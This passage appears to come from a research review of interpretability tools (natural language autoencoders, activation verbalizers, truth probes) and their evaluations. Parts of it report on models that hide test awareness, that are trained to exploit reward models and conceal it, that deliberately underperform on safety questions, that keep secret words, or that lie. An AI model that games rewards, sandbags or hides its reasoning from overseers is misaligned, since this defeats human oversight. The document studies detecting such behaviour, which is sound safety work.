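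Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar result in a released NLA for an open model. A paraphrase by an unrelated model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description. These tests make a code based on exact wording unlikely, but they can't exclude one based on content. If the verbalizer regularly wrote "marbles" for apples, a faithful paraphrase would preserve the error, and the reconstructor could learn to translate it back.

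### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

To test whether the descriptions identify anything the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one. They asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model started that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

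The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edit}}) - R(z_{\text{orig}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Subtracting the two reconstructions should cancel the errors they share. At a high enough strength $\alpha$, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

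Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", the steering vector might just promote that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of how even numbers were treated, and steered with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had a smaller effect. The result may not be robust, since the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear on Anthropic's public interface.

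Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) suggests a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers are penalized. The steering shows that the edited content can affect the answer, but it doesn't show whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

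### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed the three Claude NLAs through training with five evaluations in which they knew what an activation should contain. The tasks include:

- classifying the text
- choosing its true continuation
- inferring a user's traits, such as occupation
- recognising when the model deliberately answers a safety-related question badly
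- telling whether a mark beside one option in a series of multiple-choice questions indicates the right answer or a wrong one

Scores improved for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On classification, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a model reading the full text would probably do well on every task, so the scores are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that an NLA is needed.

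Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed harder tests for Qwen3-8B. One set involved identifying an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen guessed these more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself. The gap probably reflects a limit on what Qwen can report when asked, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

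They also found that more training can make descriptions less useful. Every score rose over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, descriptions got worse at indicating a book's period and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Information that matters to an auditor may contribute little to rebuilding the activation, and training will then tend to replace it with information that contributes more.

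Another limit comes from reading only one layer. An NLA trained on layer 24 was tested on six secret words that fine-tuned models had learned to conceal, and it found the words more reliably from the activations of earlier layers than from those of layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing then trained a version that receives activations from layers 8 to 35 together, and it recovered these words more often.

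### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Models sometimes say that they suspect a safety test, but they could also suspect one without saying so. To look for unstated suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description of the activation at each one. They flagged a transcript if a grading model found awareness of a test in at least one description. The grading model agreed with human judgements on 97% of 186 examples.

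In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was below 1% on ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

No one can observe what the model really believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded as expected to three changes:

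- **Real use instead of a test.** Only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers built vectors from the difference between prompts that announced a test and matched prompts that did not. Adding them raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting them lowered it.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

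These controls show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this need not be a belief about being tested, since a state that represents artificial prompts or benchmark formatting could respond in the same way. Some of the flagged descriptions mostly just name a benchmark's format. The increase under steering is also weak evidence, because the verbalizer may just be describing the vector the researchers added, although the decrease is harder to explain that way.

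The percentages depend heavily on the number of descriptions. If each one independently had a probability $p$ of being flagged, the share of flagged transcripts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

A $p$ of only 0.6% gives a rate of 26%, the same as on SWE-bench Verified. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. The measure can also miss suspicion. In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion. Even descriptions taken from tokens next to those statements did not mention suspicion.

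NLAs also helped in an auditing exercise with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the models that score its answers during training, and to hide this. An AI auditor with an NLA identified this motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. This NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint, while NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed individual habits but not the motive behind them.

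### Which claims are true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 to split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims and check them against the text. More general claims were more likely to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives the rates as 64% for claims about a theme, 28% for those about a named entity and 24% for those about a detail. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, when a passage discussed Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

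Claims that recurred across descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers measured recurrence by generating descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counting how often each claim in the final description had appeared in the earlier ones. The ten descriptions are not independent evidence, however, because neighbouring activations draw on much of the same text and could cause the verbalizer to make the same mistake repeatedly.

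The reconstructor is less useful for identifying false claims. If false claims don't reflect the activation, deleting them should increase the reconstruction error only slightly. On average, deleting a true claim did increase the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the differences were too noisy to judge individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a more precise test, which reverses one claim and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. It warns that if the edit changes anything else, the claim can look several times more important than it is.

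Denamganaï's results show the problem. The reconstructor matched activations with their own descriptions, rather than with descriptions from other conversations, in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it matched the activation with the original only 60.2% of the time. This is about 1.5 standard errors above chance, given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. A human reader would be at a further disadvantage, because the test could compare the reconstructor's output with the real activation and a reader can't.

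All these checks test claims about the text. Claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and test them by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the model switched language. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

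### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested how much the warm start matters by training two NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B. One started from Claude's best guesses about each text, and the other from statements that Claude had deliberately made false. Another Claude model then judged how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text.

| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | True claims before | True claims after |
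|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same reconstruction quality, although one's descriptions contained about ten times as many true claims as the other's. Reinforcement learning also made the normally trained NLA's descriptions less truthful, but it did remove irrelevant material. When every warm-start summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that call disappeared from the descriptions within 100 rounds. Training seems to discard text that doesn't help reconstruction, whether or not it is true.

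A few correct words may account for most of the score. Even the deliberately false summaries usually quoted the text's last token correctly. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA using only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about that token, it still reached an FVE of 0.67.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, also found that false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, in all three open models they trained on. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in the Claude models. Differences in the models or the scoring could explain this. Lek and colleagues count any claim that the preceding text doesn't support, which may include guesses about what comes next.

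They trace part of the problem to the loss. Take all the activations that could have produced a description $z$, and let $\mu_z$ be their mean. Because activations and reconstructions have length 1, the average error of a reconstruction $u$ is $2 - 2\,\mu_z\cdot u$, so the lowest error possible is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert\mu_z\rVert$$

The reward depends only on the mean of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right still average to zero, so the best possible error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for this correct information.

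Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor recover "right". The table compares this method with the standard one and with Anthropic's released NLAs, using a language model as the judge.

| Target model and NLA | Text classified correctly | True continuation chosen from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
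|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, released | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard method | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, released | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, standard method | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 60.8% |

Flow-NLA reduces false and unsupported claims with little loss of useful information, but most claims still fail the check. Its reward still measures only how well a description helps to rebuild the activation, so a false claim that helps can increase the reward.

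Bazzani and Mossing reward truth directly. A judge reads the text and scores the accuracy of each description's claims. This reward made descriptions vague and heavily hedged when it was used throughout training, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong. Claims became substantially more accurate, with a much smaller increase in vagueness, when the reward was used only for a final 50 rounds, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected by steering.

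### Beyond the activations used in training

Despite their errors, the released NLAs can describe vectors unlike any they were trained on. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations for single words in four open models, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions contained the expected fourth word ("queen" in this example) 80 to 87% of the time, and almost never the subtracted word. When the NLA's descriptions of the third word's activation alone had never included the expected word, its descriptions of the combined vector still did in 77 to 82% of cases. The verbalizer was therefore responding to the combined vector, and not just producing associations with one of the words in it.

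An NLA also works on lightly fine-tuned copies of its target model without retraining. Among the four target models, reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. This matters for auditing because training a new NLA for every copy would be expensive. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the released NLAs to twelve fine-tuned models that each conceal a secret word. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27% of token positions, so an auditor who read the description of one random position would usually miss it.

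## Do descriptions report what the model knows or what the describer knows?

A description can reflect what the target model knows or what the verbalizer knows, and many of the usual tests don't distinguish the two. The verbalizer, itself a language model, can recover the input text from an activation and then answer from its own knowledge. In tests on facts that only the target model had learned, verbalizers failed completely on invented biographies but did much better on secret words.

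With the champagne prompt, for example, a verbalizer that answers "France" may have read the country from the target's computation, or it may have recovered only the word "champagne" and supplied the country from its own knowledge. Most verbalizers start as copies of their target and have nearly all of its knowledge, so a correct answer doesn't show which happened.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalizers reveal anything that the input text and ordinary prompting do not.

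### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues first used the kind of fact-extraction test that Ghandeharioun and colleagues had used for Patchscopes, with questions about a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. They compared Patchscopes, which receives one activation, with a LatentQA verbalizer, which receives the activations of every token. They then gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, with no activations.

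In a second experiment, they trained another model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild a text from its layer 15 activations. It recovered the test texts almost word for word when given the activations of every token, but when given only the last token's activation, it usually kept the kind of sentence and got the details wrong. For example, it turned "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". An ordinary copy of the model then answered the questions from the recovered text.

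The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| What the answering model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Every token's activation (LatentQA verbalizer) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text recovered from every token's activation | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text recovered from one activation | 0.31 | 0.22 |

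Neither verbalizer did better on average than a model that only read the text. The Patchscopes score for Llama is also unstable. It rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same experiment on their processors in sequence instead of in parallel. As usual, the scoring favored Patchscopes, which got one attempt at each of 32 layers and received credit if any attempt succeeded. With a single attempt from layer 15, its average for Llama was about 0.10, compared with 0.31 for recovered text.

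These results show that a good score on this test is not evidence of privileged information. The trained verbalizer may still have used the target's knowledge. The two were copies of the same model, so the answers would be mostly the same whichever one supplied the facts.

The trained verbalizer beat the text reader on questions about athletes, scoring 0.84 against 0.76 on their sports. But the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which penalised the text reader for its longer replies. On questions about which countries foods come from, the text reader scored higher, with 0.58 against 0.45.

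An answer can also come from the question. In one example, the text was about a New Zealand coin, and the question asked for the official currency but added that it "must be" a different currency. The trained verbalizer replied, "The official currency is indeed the Shekel."

### Recovering the text on purpose

Text inversion is a problem for researchers who want to know what a model has computed, but it can be a good way to find out what the model has read. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The first rebuilds the text from an activation without seeing any question, and the second answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the mistake was already in the rebuilt text.

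The first model was trained to reproduce the source text, then wrote eight versions for each activation. Further training favoured versions that kept names and numbers and let another model answer questions correctly. The test used the last token's activation from texts of up to 64 tokens, with one question about the gist of each text and one about a detail. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two-step method scored 0.61, a LatentQA verbalizer 0.48, an activation oracle 0.42 and Patchscopes 0.03.

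The two-step method's lead may be partly due to the scoring, because the same model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers. Before the reward-based training, the method scored 0.46, slightly below the LatentQA verbalizer. The training also made the rebuilt texts more repetitive, and in 28% of them at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats. Even with the work split into two steps, the first model can still fill gaps with plausible invented details.

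### People who exist only in the target's training

To test for privileged information, Li and colleagues trained the target on facts that the verbalizer had not seen. They invented 72 people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and fine-tuned the target on about 36,000 biographies and interviews that mentioned these facts. In the test, the target's input is only "My name is" and a name, and the verbalizer has to supply the person's attributes.

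This test, PersonaQA, has three versions. The original gives people attributes that fit their names, the shuffled version reassigns the attributes at random, and the fantasy version makes up both names and attributes. The last three columns show how often each method named the right country with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | Example | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
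| Original | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 72% in the first row may not reflect what the target model knows, because a verbalizer can guess Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz. The shuffled version shows that it was probably guessing. There, the LatentQA verbalizer's answers matched the original countries 94% of the time, even though this target had never learned them.

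The shuffled version still allows lucky guesses, because its answers are real sports, games and countries. Patchscopes named the right sport 24% of the time and the right board game 27%, but an ordinary model that received no activations and guessed 32 times scored 19% on both. Even if each guess had a 1% chance of being right, at least one of 32 independent guesses would be right more than a quarter of the time.

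The fantasy version rules out both shortcuts. Nothing about the name Gravos Brixuna suggests Veloria, and a model that has never seen the word "Veloria" is very unlikely to produce it by chance, so a correct answer would be strong evidence that the verbalizer had read the target's knowledge. Both verbalizers scored 0.00 on all six attributes, although the target could recall 50% to 92% of the answers, depending on the attribute.

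The verbalizers may have failed because they could not write words they had never seen, or because the activations did not contain the facts. To investigate, Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers per attribute. They taught the target model about all 200 people and the verbalizer about 160 of them, then tested on the other 40. Across the six attributes, the LatentQA verbalizer now averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes averaged 0.35.

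The researchers then reversed the test. They took activations from the original Llama, which had learned nothing about the fantasy world, and gave them to the verbalizers that had. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but the LatentQA verbalizer averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. The comparison with the earlier test is not exact, because this time the verbalizers had learned the names. Still, they did at least as well when the target had not learned about the fantasy world, so their earlier improvement is little evidence that they were reading the target's knowledge.

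### Do the test conditions explain the failures?

The LatentQA verbalizer also failed on the fantasy version, even though it received the activations of every token in the prompt. So the zeros can't be explained by a single activation holding too little information.

Layer choice is a more serious concern. The main tests averaged results over layers 1 to 15 of Llama's 32, and in the earliest of these the target may not have retrieved anything about the person yet. But an average of 0.00 means almost no success at any of the 15 layers, including those near the middle. The researchers also tested layers 20 to 31 with a prompt that listed a person's shuffled attributes and ended with "Their name is". Patchscopes gave the full name in 15 to 19% of cases when the verbalizer had learned the same facts as the target, and never when it had learned the original, unshuffled facts.

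That mismatched verbalizer did get part of the name right in up to 14% of cases when given activations from the last few layers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the target being about to write the first name, so that the verbalizer's remaining layers could finish producing it. Success with a late activation may therefore show only that the verbalizer completed the target's output.

The strongest defence of the verbalizers is that the facts may be barely readable in the activations. On the larger fantasy set, the researchers trained linear probes on the last token's activation at layer 15 and tested them on people left out of training. The probes averaged 0.25, ranging from 0.18 for countries to 0.38 for foods. Guessing among ten equally common answers would give 0.10. A model can know a fact and still not represent it after reading "My name is", since that prompt contains no question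 about the person's favourite food. The fantasy result is therefore evidence that the verbalizers didn't report the target's knowledge, but it doesn't show that a better verbalizer could have recovered all of it.

Model size may also matter, since Li and colleagues used only models with about 8 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles for three open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using their own shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people. As in their secret-keeping tests, they trained the oracles only on the original models' activations. Across the three models, the oracles were about 14% accurate, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. The oracles' accuracy rose as the researchers added more kinds of training data.

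The oracle reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but oracles with narrower training did about as well. The result is encouraging, though an oracle can still score on the shuffled version by guessing common answers. Running the same oracle on activations from the original model would show how much of its score comes from guessing.

The targets' knowledge was also fragile. The fine-tuned open models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. Yet for Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned models themselves, which is hard to explain if the oracles read nothing from the activations.

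### Secrets that do come from the target

The best evidence that verbalizers can convey privileged information comes from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, which fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". All three copies received the same prompts, which contained none of these words.

Where the text was identical, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12 to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The verbalizer was also the same, so the information must have come from the activations rather than from text inversion or the verbalizer's own knowledge.

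This is consistent with the fantasy result. "Moon" is an ordinary word that the verbalizer could already use, and fine-tuning had trained the target to hint at it throughout a conversation. "Veloria", by contrast, is a new word, and the target may not have represented it after reading a name. Verbalizers may therefore be better at revealing what a model is currently likely to talk about than at searching everything it has learned.

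Descriptions may also be poor at explaining why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing gave 30 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B with a mark beside each correct answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to check whether it had caused the error, and tested whether the autoencoder's description showed this. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and giving the verbalizer more layers didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related study in which several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than a transcript reader at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done if the prompt had been different.

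### Which model should do the describing?

One way to separate the two models' knowledge is to use a verbalizer from a different model family. If the verbalizer reports a fact it doesn't know, the fact probably came from the target. But when Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six kinds of fact, while a Llama verbalizer scored between 0.41 and 0.84. They say inadequate training might explain the low scores. Zhao and colleagues had more success with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which rebuilt texts from Llama's activations slightly better than a Llama model trained the same way.

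Using a copy of the target may still have an advantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them, even a more capable one. The evidence is mixed, though. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted the randomness setting of their own output no better than that of other models' output. If copies do read activations best, researchers face a trade-off, because a copy's own knowledge is also the hardest to separate from the target's.

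### Four controls

These experiments suggest four controls for any claim that a description reveals something about a target model.

A text-only baseline should have another model answer the same questions from everything the target model had read, with the same answer length and number of attempts. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested such a text reader on why a model was about to change course. The reader got none of 181 answers right when given only the few tokens the oracle's activations came from, and 51 right when also given the user's prompt. A baseline given too little text can therefore make an oracle look better than it is.

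Ideally, the text reader would also get the same training as the verbalizer. Bauer and colleagues once trained such a model and found that it performed about as well as their oracle, though they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the result is correct, an oracle could still show what a particular activation contains but would add little to monitoring when the full transcript is available.

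A baseline that reads the input text may use words that the activations no longer preserve, so it can't show exactly how much of the verbalizer's performance text inversion could explain. A second baseline should recover text from the same activations and answer from that text alone. If the verbalizer does no better than this inversion baseline, its answers may contain nothing beyond the input. If it does better, the inverter may be weak, so the researchers also need to report how accurately the inverter recovers the text.

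A test should use a fact that the target has learned, that the verbalizer has not, and that can't be guessed from the prompt. Researchers should check that the target can recall the fact, and a probe can help show whether it is readable at the chosen layer and position. They should also run the verbalizer on a model that never learned the fact, as in the reversed PersonaQA experiment. Li and colleagues suggest a version without invented people, which uses inputs that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently. The verbalizer should then switch to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations.

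The first three controls concern where a description comes from. The fourth, an intervention, tests whether the target uses the information. Researchers have to change the activation to match an edited description and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly, as in the "rabbit" and "mouse" experiment. A good reconstruction score can't replace this step. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* argues that how much a claim helps rebuild an activation can differ from how sensitive the model is to that claim. The intervention also needs a comparison with a random change of the same size, since a large enough change can alter an answer regardless of the description.

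## At which depth does truth become readable, and how general is the signal?

In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe can separate true statements about cities from false ones at layer 4 of 32, but its output reverses when a sentence contains "not". The same kind of probe works on both forms only around the middle layers. The truth of statements about arithmetic and counting becomes readable later and less clearly. Probes transfer well between some kinds of statement and badly between others, so researchers disagree about whether a model has one general truth signal or many narrow ones.

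### Statements and answers

In most of these experiments, the model reads a complete statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Researchers record the activation at the last token, usually the full stop, and train a probe to predict whether the statement is true. The labels are based on the facts, so if the model has a fact wrong, even a probe that perfectly reads the model's belief will disagree with the label.

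Other studies probe whether a model's own answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models answer questions from ten datasets in their own words, then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each answer matched the reference answer. The middle to later layers usually gave the best results, but the choice of token mattered too. On trivia questions for Mistral 7B Instruct, the probe's AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.71 at the last token the model wrote and 0.85 at the end of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

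A probe on a model's own answers can do well just by detecting that a question is hard for the model. Orgad and colleagues found a strong signal right after the question, before the model had written anything, and suggest that it reflects the model's general ability to answer. Such a signal indicates how likely the model is to be right, but doesn't show whether a particular sentence is true.

### The problem with "not"

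Schouten, Bloem and colleagues recount in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) that Azaria and Mitchell built early truth probes by training classifiers on activations from simple true and false statements. The classifiers judged truth better than the language model's own predictions did, but their outputs also correlated with sentence length and word frequency.

Burns and colleagues did without labels. Their method, Contrast Consistent Search, uses pairs made of a statement and its negation, with activations $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$. It looks for a probe $p$ that minimises

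$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[1 - p(x_i^+) - p(x_i^-)\big]^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement, which would add 0.25 to the loss per pair, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 add only 0.01. But neither term measures truth, so any feature that takes opposite values in the two halves of each pair satisfies them equally well. Schouten and colleagues cite a proof by Farquhar and colleagues that for any such probe there is an arbitrary one with the same loss.

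Levinstein and Herrmann then reproduced both methods and found that the probes failed on negated versions of their data, even when the training data included negated statements. The probes might have learned something that only correlates with truth in their training sentences, or the models might not represent truth in the same way in "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Berlin is not the capital of Germany".

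### A probe at every layer

Most of these studies covered only one or a few layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate linear probe on the last token's activation at every layer, for nine tasks and four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe's weight vector is the truth direction for its layer. The table shows at what depth truth became readable in Llama 3.1 8B when the probes were tested on new statements of the same kind as their training data.

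| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | Early, almost perfectly from layer 4 |
| One negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers |
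| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | Late, to an AUC of about 0.8 |
| Counting two countries, six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece | Late |
| Sum with one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late, with an AUC of about 0.65 at layer 12 |
| Sum with two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late and less clearly |
| Sum with three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late and less clearly |

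Only one of the counting tasks followed the same pattern as the simple facts. It listed two cities, and the model can check whether both are in France without counting. The probe performed worse when the researchers lengthened the list to three cities, but adding a fourth or fifth made little difference, so the difficulty seems to come more from counting itself than from the length of the list.

High scores in the early layers were misleading. Probes trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" had an AUC close to zero on negated sentences in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they consistently ranked the false ones above the true ones.

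A probe that detects only whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way. It would be right about every affirmative sentence and rank "Paris is not in France" as truer than "Paris is not in Australia". The near-perfect score at layer 4 is therefore poor evidence that the model has represented the truth of the whole sentence by that layer. Probes trained on the same sentences in the middle layers also worked on negated sentences.

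The probes' directions also changed at about the same depth. For simple facts, probes from early layers pointed in different directions, while those from later layers pointed in more similar ones. The directions converged less for sums and longer counting tasks.

### Two directions for one property

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (*Truth is Universal*, 2024) had already offered a geometric explanation of the negation problem. They found that true and false statements separate in a plane defined by two directions. Along the general truth direction, $t_G$, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, the sides swap for negated statements.

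Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If $\mu$ is the average activation and we ignore everything else that varies between sentences, the activation is

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false is $2(t_G + t_P)$. For negated ones, it is $2(t_G - t_P)$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore learns the direction $t_G + t_P$. If the two directions are at right angles, its score for any statement is

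$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(h-\mu) = \tau\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + p\,\lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

When $p = -1$, the bracket becomes a subtraction. The probe inverts on negated statements if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, and works on them if $t_G$ is longer.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama 3.1 8B's activations each direction explains. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 and $t_G$ about 0.10. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was falling. The table uses these shares as rough proxies for the squared lengths to show what a probe trained on affirmative sentences would do with one statement, its negation and a matching pair about Australia.

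| Sentence | True? | Sign along $t_G$ | Sign along $t_P$ | Score at layer 7 | Score at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | + | + | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Paris is not in France | No | − | + | 0.28 | 0 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | − | − | −0.48 | −0.66 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | + | − | −0.28 | 0 |

At layer 7, the false sentence "Paris is not in France" scores well above the true sentence "Paris is not in Australia", the inversion Poulis and colleagues observed. At layer 12 the probe doesn't separate them, and after that it should rank them correctly. In the fourth column, $t_P$ has the same sign for a sentence and its negation, so it tracks whether Paris is associated with the country, not whether the sentence is true.

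Bürger and colleagues analyzed layer 12 of a closely related model, Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are about equally strong at that layer. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how models represent truth. This strengthens the case for the general direction, since $t_G$ is the one that remains in the later layers, but a study of one layer can give the wrong idea of how closely truth and polarity are linked.

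Bürger and colleagues turned their finding into a classifier. As *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the classifier first finds a truth direction by least squares, then a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements regardless of truth. It projects each activation onto both directions and classifies the resulting pair of numbers. According to the online summary of *Truth is Universal*, the method classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. It also detected 95% of lies in scenarios where the model itself lied after some preliminary context, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression, though there were only 52 such scenarios.

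### Is the fault in the probe or the model?

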